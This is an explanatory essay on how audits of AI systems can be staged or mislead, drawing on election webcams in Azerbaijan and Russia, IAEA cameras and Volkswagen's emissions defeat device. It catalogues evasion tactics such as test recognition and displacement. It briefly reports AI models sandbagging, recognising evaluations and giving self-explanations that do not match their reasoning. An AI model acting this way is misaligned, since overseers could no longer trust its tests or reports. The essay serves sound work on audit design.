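# Can audits of AI systems be staged? How cameras, logs, tests and dashboards can mislead an overseer

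## What an audit sees, and five ways the view can mislead

An audit is a systematic check on whether an organisation, process or product meets some standard. Accountants audit company books, and inspectors audit factories and kitchens. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit as independent and evidence-based. They distinguish internal audits by an organisation's own staff from external audits by outsiders, and note that the public seldom sees the results of internal audits and tends not to find them credible. Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) are more recent, but their results already affect important decisions. Companies and governments rely partly on tests of new AI models when they make decisions about releasing them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more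 than 100 experts contributed.

Auditors hardly ever see the whole process they are judging. In a restaurant inspection, the process is how the cooks store and handle food throughout the year. The inspector sees only an hour of it and a sheet of fridge temperatures, and infers from these that the kitchen is safe to eat from. The hour and the sheet are the audit view, which is the part of a process that an overseer sees. In other audits, the view may be a camera feed, a log, a test result, a search result or a score. The auditee is the person, company or system being checked, in this case the restaurant.

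The inference needs several things to be true. The kitchen on the inspector's list has to be the place where the cooks prepare the food. Tuesday's hour has to resemble the other hours, and what the owner showed has to resemble what the owner didn't show. The temperatures on the sheet have to be the temperatures in the fridge. And the inspector has to be willing to write down a bad result. Each of these can fail:

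- Displacement: the auditee moves the conduct to a place or stage that nobody watches. The cooks gut the fish in a garage across the road, which is not on the inspector's list.
- Test recognition: the auditee tells a check apart from ordinary operation and behaves differently during it. A waiter knows the inspector's car, and the gloves go on when it pulls up.
- Selective display: the auditee chooses, cleans or substitutes what the overseer gets to see. The owner opens the new fridge and walks the inspector past the old one.
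- Falsified record: a log, report or answer does not match what happened. On Friday afternoon someone fills in a week of fridge temperatures without having looked at the thermometer.
- Compromised auditor: the auditor's selection, pay, access or right to publish depends on the auditee. The restaurant hires its own inspector, and never hires a strict one twice.

One case can involve several of these, but it helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. An inspector who arrives on foot and unannounced will catch the cooks without gloves but won't find out about the garage. A second thermometer will expose the invented temperatures but not the old fridge.

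Research on AI audits has been slow to account for this. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) complain in *Fade to grey* that the field mostly assumes the audited system answers truthfully, although the auditor wants an accurate assessment and the operator wants something else, such as profit. Their standard counterexample is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when the software detected an emissions test.

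### Staging, gaming and looking at too little

Suppose the town grades kitchens partly on the number of sinks for washing hands. An owner who rents four sinks for the day of the visit is staging, which means deliberately arranging the audit view so that it misrepresents the process. If the owner instead installs four permanent sinks that no cook ever uses, that is gaming, which means improving a measure without improving what it stands for. The permanent sinks are real, so the inspector counts them correctly and would count the same number on a surprise visit. But the number of sinks is no longer a good sign of clean hands, and more surprise visits won't fix that. A better measure might, such as swabs from the cooks' hands.

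Staging and gaming are not always easy to tell apart. A developer who tunes an AI model to do well on a known test could be doing either. A reasonable rule of thumb is to ask whether the auditor saw the same system that is in everyday use. It is staging if someone arranged for the auditor to see a different system, and closer to gaming if the system is the same but its score makes it look better than it is.

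An audit can also mislead when nobody does anything wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, call one family of such mistakes "abstraction errors": the auditor examines a part, or a simplified version, and treats it as enough to judge the whole. For example, an auditor might test one AI model in isolation and conclude that its maker manages risk well, when the maker may run other models internally or guard them badly. Findings can also go out of date, as when a kitchen passes a fair inspection in March and its fridge breaks down in July. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

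### What there is to audit in AI

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its answers come from training rather than from rules written out by its developer. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of internal numbers, until the program predicts a very large body of text well. Further training adjusts the weights so that the answers score better with human or automatic graders. An agent is an AI system, now usually built around a language model, that can use tools and act with little or no human supervision, for example by creating files, doing things on the web or handing work to other agents.

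An evaluation is any systematic assessment of such a model or system, before or after release. A benchmark is a standardised evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and usually a score, so that people can compare models. Production is the real use of a model after deployment, as opposed to testing. A system card is a developer's description of a system's behaviour and risks, typically including results from its own tests and sometimes from outsiders' tests.

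An overseer usually wants to know how the model behaves in production, but infers this from four kinds of evidence: the model's answers to test questions, an agent's actions and the logs of them, benchmark scores, and the developer's own reports. All four can miss problems even when nobody has faked anything. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed the change.

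*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if someone reports it selectively, and that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to do so. The paper examines 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by third parties. It scores how fully each report covered several features, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The scope of the evaluation averaged 1.25, and the auditors' access and resources averaged 0.35. Integrity, which covers how the auditors were selected and paid, had the lowest average, 0.15. These scores measure disclosure, so an excellent evaluation could still have a low-scoring report. But they mean that a reader of a typical report could not have ruled out a compromised auditor.

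### When nobody meant to mislead

Someone may set out to fool a restaurant inspector, but a trained model may mislead an auditor without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, including things that have little to do with the skill the graders had in mind. For example, many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and Bengio and colleagues note that models can find the right option by shortcuts, which inflates the result. Data contamination, where benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, also raises the score above what the model's ability warrants. A developer can cause this by accident when collecting text from the web on a large scale.

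Models can also perform below their ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Evaluation awareness, in which a model can tell a test from real use, has become more common.

A model's account of itself can be a false record without anyone having lied. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. An overseer who files one of these mismatched explanations as the reason for a decision is keeping a false record, whether or not the model can intend to deceive.

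So an AI audit often examines both the developer and the model. An honest developer may still pass on a misleading view because the model misled the developer first. The word "staging" implies intent, which fits people and companies well enough. For a model, it is usually safer to describe the behaviour (it acted differently under test, its answer did not match the facts) and leave the motive open.

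### Kinds of access

How much an auditor can learn depends heavily on the access the auditee gives them. Casper and colleagues sort access into the kinds below. In a black-box audit, the auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot inspect the model itself.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Answers to test questions; whether hand-made attacks get past the safeguards | Many rare failures and hidden triggers; whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it |
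| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | The same, with better-aimed attacks | Most of the internals |
| White-box | The weights, the internal signals as the model runs, and the ability to train it further | Failures that calculation finds faster than guesswork; what the model knows; dormant abilities that extra training brings out | How the developer built the model, and from what data |
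| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results, details of deployment | Whether a flaw comes from the data or from a design decision; whether test questions leaked into training; how the developer handles known risks | The model's behaviour, unless the auditor can also run it |

The weakness of black-box audits that matters most for staging is that the auditor sees only the answers to the questions asked. A developer who knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that serious audits need white-box and outside-the-box access, and that an audit report should state which access the auditor had.

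Le Merrer and Tredan accept much of this but see drawbacks. An auditor can question any system from outside, while methods that use a system's internals need tailoring to each one, and platforms change quickly. The auditor also comes to rely on whatever the company discloses, which gives the company another thing to manipulate. They want auditors to assume as little as possible about the system and to verify any disclosures by outside means, such as legal powers to access data on the company's servers. Both sides consider extra information useful but disagree about how far an auditor can trust it when it comes from the company being audited.

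Brundage and colleagues address the same problem with a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months with black-box access and some documents, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not intentional concealment. The second level takes months and adds partial access to internals, staff interviews and repeats of a sample of the company's own tests, which is enough to catch cherry-picked results but not a sophisticated fraud. At the third, an auditor has full access over several years and should detect most concealment. Only the top level, with continuous monitoring, unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware, is meant for an auditee who is actively trying to deceive. An audit costs roughly $300,000–$600,000 at the lowest level and several million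 dollars a year at the upper two. The upper two levels were not feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

Access to people is harder to specify than access to files. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture stayed off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered four outside assessors unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers, as each evaluation required, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

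The limits on those discussions drew criticism. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees are the ones who can tell outsiders what they are missing, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. These limits don't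 show that OpenAI hid anything, but they give the company some control over what its assessors see, which is the central complaint of Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Questions for each case

A good fake and an honest view can look the same to an overseer, who usually needs another source of information to tell them apart. This makes failed audits worth reconstructing in some detail, whether the auditee was a polling station, a car or a language model. What did the overseer see? What did the view leave out? Who controlled the view, and could they have changed it without the overseer noticing? Did someone find the gap by luck, from an insider, or with a method that others could use again? What closed the gap, if anything, and by how much?

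## Cameras in polling stations in Azerbaijan and Russia

For the presidential election of October 2008, Azerbaijan's Central Election Commission put webcams in 500 of the country's roughly 5,400 polling stations and streamed the footage live online. International observers had never found an Azerbaijani election up to standard (Herron 2012). Russia followed in March 2012 with webcams in over 90,000 stations, nearly all of them, and more than 2.5 million people registered to watch.

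After allegations of fraud in Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011 set off the largest protests since the fall of the Soviet Union, Prime Minister Vladimir Putin ordered cameras to broadcast future elections from polling stations. There are two explanations for this decision, and both could be true. Faikina (2022), in *Essays on the Political Economy of Development*, reads it as an attempt to win back the public's trust. The Monkey Cage's *Implications of Finding that Webcams Shift Locus of Electoral Fraud* (2012) suggests a more cynical motive. In 2011, people had used mobile phones to film ballot stuffing, and the videos spread online. Official cameras would push local officials, who still had to deliver votes, towards methods that are harder to film.

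Local officials still had to produce the result the regime wanted, but Herron points out that the authorities had punished many of them after the 2005 election, and blatant fraud on video could get them punished again. The Azerbaijani cameras were fixed and showed a general view of the room without sound. Viewers could watch voters come and go, which made it risky for officials to report far more voters than had turned up. But viewers couldn't follow anyone who stepped out of the frame or read the numbers that officials wrote on the results form.

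### Azerbaijan: lower turnout and odd last digits

Herron found that stations with webcams reported lower turnout than stations without them. According to *Azerbaijan Webcam Redux*, a post on his blog Vse na vybory, the gap appeared at every reporting time in both the 2008 election and a 2009 referendum. There was weaker evidence that cameras also lowered reported support for the regime.

A simple comparison like this can mislead, because the commission decided where the cameras went. Sjoberg, then a researcher at New York University, therefore matched stations with cameras to similar stations without them, based on size, district, past turnout and degree of competition. Turnout was again lower at the stations with cameras. Stuffing a ballot box inflates turnout, so he took this as a sign of less stuffing. But the cameras had no effect on the ruling party's share of the vote, according to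 the abstract of his paper, which Election Updates reproduces. Sjoberg suspected that officials were inventing the totals instead, and looked for evidence in the last digits of the vote counts.

Suppose a candidate honestly gets 347 votes at one station. If a few people had stayed at home, the count might have been 346 or 341, and there is no political reason for it to end in 7 rather than 1. Across many stations, about a tenth of the counts should end in each digit. Beber and Scacco prove in *What the Numbers Say* (2012) that this holds for a wide range of vote distributions. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people who made up numbers favoured some digits over others, even when they had an incentive to be random. So if some last digits turn up too often, someone may have invented the totals. The test can't detect stuffed ballots, because officials can stuff a box and then count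 its contents correctly.

Sjoberg used a chi-square test. With N vote counts, each last digit should appear about N/10 times. For each of the ten digits, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected number and divides it by N/10, then adds the results. The p-value is the probability that honest counts would give a sum at least that large, assuming their last digits are evenly spread. It was 0.61 at stations without cameras, which is consistent with evenly spread digits, and below 0.05 at stations with cameras. Sjoberg concluded that officials had fabricated totals at the monitored stations. If so, the cameras led officials to move the fraud from the ballot box to the results form.

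That conclusion depends heavily on the digit test, which has several weaknesses. Beber and Scacco themselves say that it can fail when many counts are very small or all fall within a narrow range. In *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* (2018), a report for the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues add that honest counters with weak arithmetic may round numbers to make the sums easier. Sample size also affects the result, because the same uneven digits can pass the test in a small sample and fail it in a large one. A careful cheat can also evade the test by using random numbers. Bochsler and colleagues describe a Russian case in which the digits matched the theory so perfectly that two researchers suspected the fraudsters had done it deliberately, as a signature. They conclude that a statistical anomaly can never be direct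 proof of fraud.

Sjoberg's comparison partly answers this, because innocent rounding should have happened at the unmonitored stations too, unless their staff were less prone to it. But he tested the two groups separately, and a significant result in only one does not establish that they differ. A direct test of the difference would be more convincing.

Observers on the ground also found more problems in the count than in the voting. OSCE's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2013) covers Azerbaijan's next presidential election, when 1,000 stations had webcams. Observers rated the voting negatively in 11% of the stations they visited, but rated 58% of the counts they watched as bad or very bad. In 15 counts, they reported manipulation of voter lists, results or official records, including votes reassigned from one candidate to another. They also saw clear signs of ballot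 stuffing, the older method, in 37 stations. The statement doesn't compare stations with and without cameras, so it can't show that the cameras caused the problems in the count.

Some officials seem to have committed fraud in the room with the camera and interfered with its view. In the town of Kurdamir, during the presidential election of April 2018, someone held a blank sheet of paper in front of the webcam for eight seconds. When the paper was removed, a different ballot box appeared to be on the table, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The new box was nearly half full, had an official logo facing the camera and sat crookedly on the edge of the other box. About two minutes later, a poll worker turned the logo away from the camera. The head of the station denied that anyone had swapped a box or covered the camera, and blamed a "technical glitch". If the swap had been neater, the eight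 seconds of blocked video might have been the only visible evidence of it.

### Russia: votes that moved next door

The best evidence that cameras displace fraud comes from Russia's 2018 presidential election. The Central Election Commission suggested cameras only for stations with more than 1,000 registered voters. A station with 1,010 voters should otherwise be much like one with 990, so Faikina estimated the cameras' effect by comparing stations just above and just below the cutoff. Her data cover 23,000 stations and 25 million registered voters, almost a quarter of the electorate. The study is a chapter of her 2022 dissertation, which lists it as in preparation for submission to a journal.

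Faikina writes in *Illusive Transparency*, a summary for a World Bank blog, that stations just above the cutoff reported about 25 fewer votes for the incumbent, Putin. Not all of them had a camera, and some smaller stations did. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of having a camera by about 60 percentage points, so an actual camera reduced Putin's reported votes by around 40 (25 divided by 0.6), or 8.3% of his total. Reported turnout fell from 67.7% to 64.2%.

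The other candidates lost no votes, so the cameras probably didn't just put people off voting. The cameras also reduced the share of stations where both turnout and Putin's share were abnormally high, a pattern common in fraudulent elections. Faikina found no sign that officials had adjusted voter registration to stay under the cutoff, and no similar jump in the 2012 results or at other cutoffs she tried. The main limitation is that the estimate applies to stations with around 1,000 voters, and the effect could have been different at much larger ones.

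Faikina then looked at unmonitored stations close to monitored ones, and found that Putin's share of the vote rose there. By her rough estimate, this made up for more than half of the votes he lost at the monitored ones. Someone who watched the video might have correctly concluded that a polling station was honest, but this wouldn't have shown that the stations nearby were honest too. Faikina cites two studies in Ghana that found similar displacement when human observers were present, so the problem isn't specific to video.

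The choice of stations also limited the damage to the regime. The cameras had a larger effect in the countryside, where fraud was more common, but only 14% of rural stations had one. Faikina calculates that Putin would have lost 55% more votes to the cameras if every station had had one. The cutoff may not have been chosen to protect him, since covering large stations first is a cheap way to cover many voters.

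Regional elections that September raised the same suspicion. According to an analysis published by Golos (2019), a Russian election-monitoring movement, about a third of the stations had cameras, mostly those with below-average turnout. In the Novosibirsk region, 866 of 2,002 stations had cameras, including only 15 of the 744 where turnout passed 50%. The analysis's explanation is that officials wanted to hide fraud, which is plausible but hard to establish from camera placement alone. Most of the region's cameras were in the city of Novosibirsk, where turnout was much lower than elsewhere. Pro-government experts say villagers are keener to vote. Monitors reply that fraud is easier in villages because nobody is there to catch it.

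### Trust in cameras

Even cameras that lose a ruler few votes may be useful to him if people trust them. Two weeks before the Russian local elections of 2019, Faikina surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,097 prospective voters. She told a randomly chosen half that many polling stations would have video monitoring, then asked everyone about their plans and opinions.

The message had the most effect on people who didn't know about such measures. Faikina identified them by asking whether they had heard of transparent ballot boxes, which is a rough proxy. Among these people, the message raised the share who fully trusted the results to be fair by 6.7 percentage points, from 22.6%. It also raised the share who intended to vote from 49.2% to about 60%. Support for the ruling party rose from 25.8% to 34.5%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The message barely changed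 the answers of people who already knew about the measures.

Faikina also tested two other explanations for why an autocrat might want cameras. One is that they frighten people into voting for the regime. About 26% of respondents feared that their employer or the local authorities would know whether they had voted, but the message about cameras didn't significantly change this. The other is that cameras convince people that the regime is popular. Respondents' estimates of the ruling party's support were 47.8% without the message and 49.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Higher trust fits the data better, although the survey measured what people said they would do, not how they voted.

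### Volunteers count the voters

The government's critics also used the cameras to count voters. In 2018 the cameras covered 46,046 stations, where more than two thirds of Russia's voters were registered. Only candidates could request the recordings afterwards, so volunteers captured the live streams from just over 8,000 stations. According to Kankiya's *Who Monitors the Vote-Riggers?*, they then watched the recordings, at seven or eight hours each, and counted the people who put a ballot in the box. Several groups used the same method and checked most of the recordings twice. Their totals differed by no more than 10 to 15 votes.

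The volunteers watched video from 84 of the 354 stations in Kabardino-Balkaria, a republic in the North Caucasus. They found a turnout of 34.6%, compared with the official 91.8% for the republic. No station's official figure matched the video. At one station in the city of Nalchik, they counted 495 voters, but the official record listed 2,040 ballots in the box. The volunteers had picked Kabardino-Balkaria because an earlier analysis suggested that turnout was especially inflated there, so the inflation was presumably smaller in the rest of Russia.

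Some of these officials had spent the day stuffing ballots in full view of the webcam, which suggests they didn't expect to get into trouble, and mostly they didn't. Investigators almost always refused to open criminal cases, and the Central Election Commission cancelled the results of only seven stations across the country, according to *Elections In A Vacuum*. In March 2019 the commission destroyed the recordings. Russian Election Monitor's *Video surveillance* adds that courts often refused to accept footage as grounds for overturning a result. In September 2021 the authorities also restricted the live streams, leaving unlimited access only to observers from the Civic Chamber, a state-controlled body.

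### What would have helped

Faikina suggests that organisations which support election monitoring insist on monitoring every station, so that votes can't be displaced to an unmonitored one nearby. Officials could still invent totals, as Sjoberg thinks they did in Azerbaijan, so monitoring also has to cover the count and every later step at which someone copies or adds up the results. In 2013 the OSCE's observers watched 95 of the 125 Azerbaijani offices that collected station results, and found that staff often skipped key checks. At an AI company, the equivalent of monitoring every station would include monitoring models that the company runs only internally.

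Gaps in the footage should count as findings. In September 2018 the Voronezh region supposedly had cameras at 200 stations but broadcast nothing on election day. In Balashikha, a city near Moscow, officials at many stations had aimed the camera so that the ballot box or the commission's table was out of sight, according to Golos (2020). Volunteers took this as a sign that the officials had something to hide. They compared recordings from 52 stations and identified more than 350 people who had voted at several of them. Cameras can break down for innocent reasons, so a gap doesn't prove fraud. But it could automatically trigger a recount, which would remove the advantage of covering the lens.

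The third remedy is to check the count independently of the people who made it. Bochsler and colleagues recommend a risk-limiting audit, in which auditors inspect a random sample of paper ballots by hand. They assume that the announced winner did not win, and accept the result only if the sample gives strong enough evidence for it. They can set the acceptable risk of missing a wrong result in advance. At 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of being caught and corrected. However, the audit works only if the paper ballots are complete and genuine, because even a perfect recount would include any ballots that officials had stuffed into the box. It is therefore much better to use both a camera on the box and an audit of the count than to use either alone.

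A cheaper check is to publish the results of every station so that anyone can add them up. Rueda, Grossman and Ge (2025), in *Do More Disaggregated Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?*, studied 123 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2020. When a country began to publish results in much finer detail, experts' ratings of irregularities such as miscounting fell by 56% of the average rating. They found no evidence that governments switched to violence or vote buying, so blocking one kind of manipulation may not always lead to another. But these are correlations. Governments that plan to cheat may choose not to publish the details, and expert ratings could miss subtler fraud.

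### Cameras in nuclear facilities

In both countries the election authorities chose the stations, installed the cameras and controlled the recordings. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, runs its own cameras. It has over 1,400 at facilities around the world, along with 400 radiation and other sensors and more than 23,000 seals. Its inspectors compare the recordings with what the facility reported doing.

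The agency assumes that someone may interfere with the equipment. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the camera housings show when someone has tampered with them and record the details. Metal seals on doors, cranes and containers have unique markings on the inside, which inspectors record before using a seal and check when it comes back. The camera also signs its images cryptographically, attaching a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the image. Later changes to the recordings can therefore be detected, which is the main property of a tamper-evident log.

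A valid signature on a video doesn't prove that the scene in front of the lens is real. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a paper by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues at the US Sandia National Laboratories, notes that someone could put a photograph of the room in front of the camera, and the resulting video would still carry a valid signature. One remedy is to place cameras so that they can see each other. Another is to shine spots of light into the scene in an unpredictable pattern and check that the same pattern appears in the video. A clock on the wall is less useful because its owner can set it to any time. Baldwin and colleagues had built a mock-up of the light system but had not yet automated the checking.

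Even a live, authentic picture can be of the wrong place. Better cameras at the monitored Russian stations would not have recorded the extra votes next door, and a signed video from Kurdamir would still have shown eight seconds of authentic paper. The IAEA therefore needs other kinds of evidence too. Its inspectors scan rooms with a laser to check that the layout matches the building plans they received. They also measure the nuclear material itself because, as an old IAEA bulletin explains, a camera may record a container leaving without showing how much is inside. Richter (2021), in *Containment and Surveillance*, says that cameras and seals can only indicate a possible diversion and treats them as a complement to accounting for the material, but adds that they have become more important in modern, highly automated plants.

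## Volkswagen's diesel cars and the emissions test

Regulators who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars had the right cars and accurate instruments on the exhaust. The cars passed for years while polluting far above the legal limit on the road, because their software detected the test.

### A published drive on rollers

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model it sells in the United States, and another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. In the main test, the car stands in a laboratory with its driven wheels on rollers. A driver follows a published pattern of speeds for 31 minutes, covering 17.8 km, while instruments measure the exhaust. The limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.043 grams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

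This half-hour indoor test was most of what auditors saw. Its fixed pattern made cars comparable and gave engineers a clear target, but it also meant that the people writing the engine software knew exactly what a test would look like.

In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted cheating US emissions tests. In 2006, supervisors realised that a diesel engine the company was developing for the US market couldn't both meet the new emissions limit and attract enough buyers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the published driving patterns used in the tests. The software let the emissions controls work well enough to pass a test, but made them much less effective on the road. In a separate 3.0-litre engine from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, the software injected less of the urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides when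 it didn't detect a test. This allowed a smaller tank for the solution, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

Some employees objected. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, borrowed from Audi, was pure "cycle-beating" and that they could not use it in that form. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told the attendees, in substance, not to get caught.

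Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start every car in road mode and to detect tests better. The new version checked the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed it in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

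### Three cars in California

European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, expected cars built for the stricter US rules to do better. It commissioned West Virginia University to check this, not to look for fraud. The work cost about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

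*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions measured with portable equipment in three cars. It doesn't name the models, which were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The table shows the average results divided by the legal limit, so any value above 1 is over the limit.

| Where the car was driven | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
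| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory, standard US test | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Los Angeles highway, 70 km | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles, 26 km | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Foothills and mountain road, 59 km | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| Central San Diego, 21 km | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| Central San Francisco, 27 km | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The drive through central Los Angeles followed almost the same streets that the designers of the US test used as their model, yet the Jetta emitted about 45 times as much there as in the laboratory. Even this comparison favored the car, because the laboratory figure included a cold start, when emissions controls work badly, while the road trips began with a warm engine.

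Thompson and colleagues could rule out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and when the portable equipment and the laboratory's instruments both measured the Passat's nitrogen oxides on the rollers, they agreed to within about 20%. But Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested, for instance, that the Passat might have too small a catalyst or might be saving urea solution, and cautioned against generalising from three cars.

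A single trip could have made a car's emissions look too high or too low. The BMW was close to the limit on most routes but about ten times over it on the mountain road, a kind of driving that the standard tests barely cover. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it was below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A gap between laboratory and road emissions is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that a car detects the test. The Volkswagens stood out because they were far over the limit on every set route.

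### Eighteen months of explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the report came out. The company set up a task force to answer regulators' questions. According to the statement of facts, supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

Road tests had exposed the gap, but CARB and the EPA still depended on Volkswagen to explain it. They asked increasingly specific questions and ran tests of their own, and Volkswagen replied with data, presentations and proposed repairs that falsely presented the problem as mechanical. This went on for more than 18 months, according to the US Justice Department's summary, reproduced in DieselNet's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to US criminal charges, agrees to pay $4.3 billion* (2017).

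Nearly half a million Volkswagen diesel cars had software that sensed an emissions test and switched on emissions controls that did not work in regular use, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). The legal term for such software is a defeat device. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its 2.0-litre cars had the software, according to a letter from CARB (2015). The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* later put the cars' emissions on the road at up to 40 times the standard.

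Volkswagen's first admission did not cover its cars with the 3.0-litre engine. CARB later tested those cars using a new screening method as well as the standard test, and Volkswagen eventually admitted that they also had a defeat device. Under the January 2017 settlement, the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $15.7 billion.

### Why the passes were no evidence

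By 2015, Volkswagen had been selling these engines for seven model years, but their long record of passed tests was not evidence that they were clean. Suppose a regulator starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a model is clean. Each pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, the chance that a clean car passes divided by the chance that a dirty one does. If clean cars always pass and dirty cars pass half the time at random, the ratio is 2, and ten passes raise the odds roughly a thousandfold. But a dirty car programmed to detect the test will pass as reliably as a clean one, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1 after any number of passes.

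More tests of the same kind or more accurate instruments would therefore not have helped. US regulations already required tests of cars that had done at least 50,000 miles, which prevents a carmaker from submitting a specially prepared new car, but those tests also took place on rollers. Thompson and colleagues note that the US required road checks for heavy vehicles but not for passenger cars.

In 2013 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned that a modern car's sensors could detect the start of a laboratory test, for example because some of its wheels weren't turning.

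### Testing on real roads

After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers it was adding checks for defeat devices to its tests, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). CARB also announced enhanced tests for diesel cars.

The European Union had started on a more thorough reform before the scandal. A working group had considered two ways to make the test less predictable: random driving patterns in the laboratory and portable measurement on the road. Random patterns would have defeated software that looked for the published pattern, but Volkswagen's later version might still have detected the test because the steering wheel doesn't move when a car is on rollers. Evidence that road testing mattered was also growing. ICCT (2014) combined measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, mostly supplied by members of the working group.

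Europe added a road test and kept the laboratory test. From September 2017, new models could emit no more than 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test. This allowance, made partly because portable equipment is less precise, fell to 1.43 times in January 2020 and 1.1 times in September 2023. For diesel cars, whose laboratory limit is 0.08 grams per kilometre, the road limit is now 0.088. In 2011, the Joint Research Centre measured an average of 0.62 on the road from the diesel cars of the day, whose limit was 0.18. The permitted gap between road and laboratory emissions has nearly closed, but the legal limit doesn't show how much cars emit in everyday use.

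Road tests can still be exploited. The European test accepts only trips within certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker could weaken its emissions controls outside those ranges. Software might also detect a test from signs such as a load that is unusual for a family car. In the California study, the Volkswagens carried about 150 kg of equipment in addition to two people. European law also lets a car reduce its emissions controls to protect the engine, and what counts as protection has been open to argument.

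Some of that argument reached the High Court in London, in a case covering roughly 1.6 million claims against several carmakers. The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ in and out of the test. The court rejected this in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026). It held that claimants must prove an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the car behave differently when it recognises the test. The court found defeat devices in various Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars, but in none of the sampled Fords, Renaults or Nissans. Appeals are likely.

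US law defines a defeat device mainly by its effect. Part of the design counts if it makes the emissions controls less effective in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. For cars, a definition based on intent will often give the same answer, because somebody had to write the software. The two definitions give different answers when nobody wrote the software that produces the effect.

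### Deliberate and acquired test recognition

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, describes a researcher who let simulated organisms evolve in a computer and used a test to remove the ones that copied themselves too fast. The survivors copied themselves slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time. Nobody had programmed them to do this. The behaviour evolved because the test removed only the organisms that copied themselves quickly while being tested.

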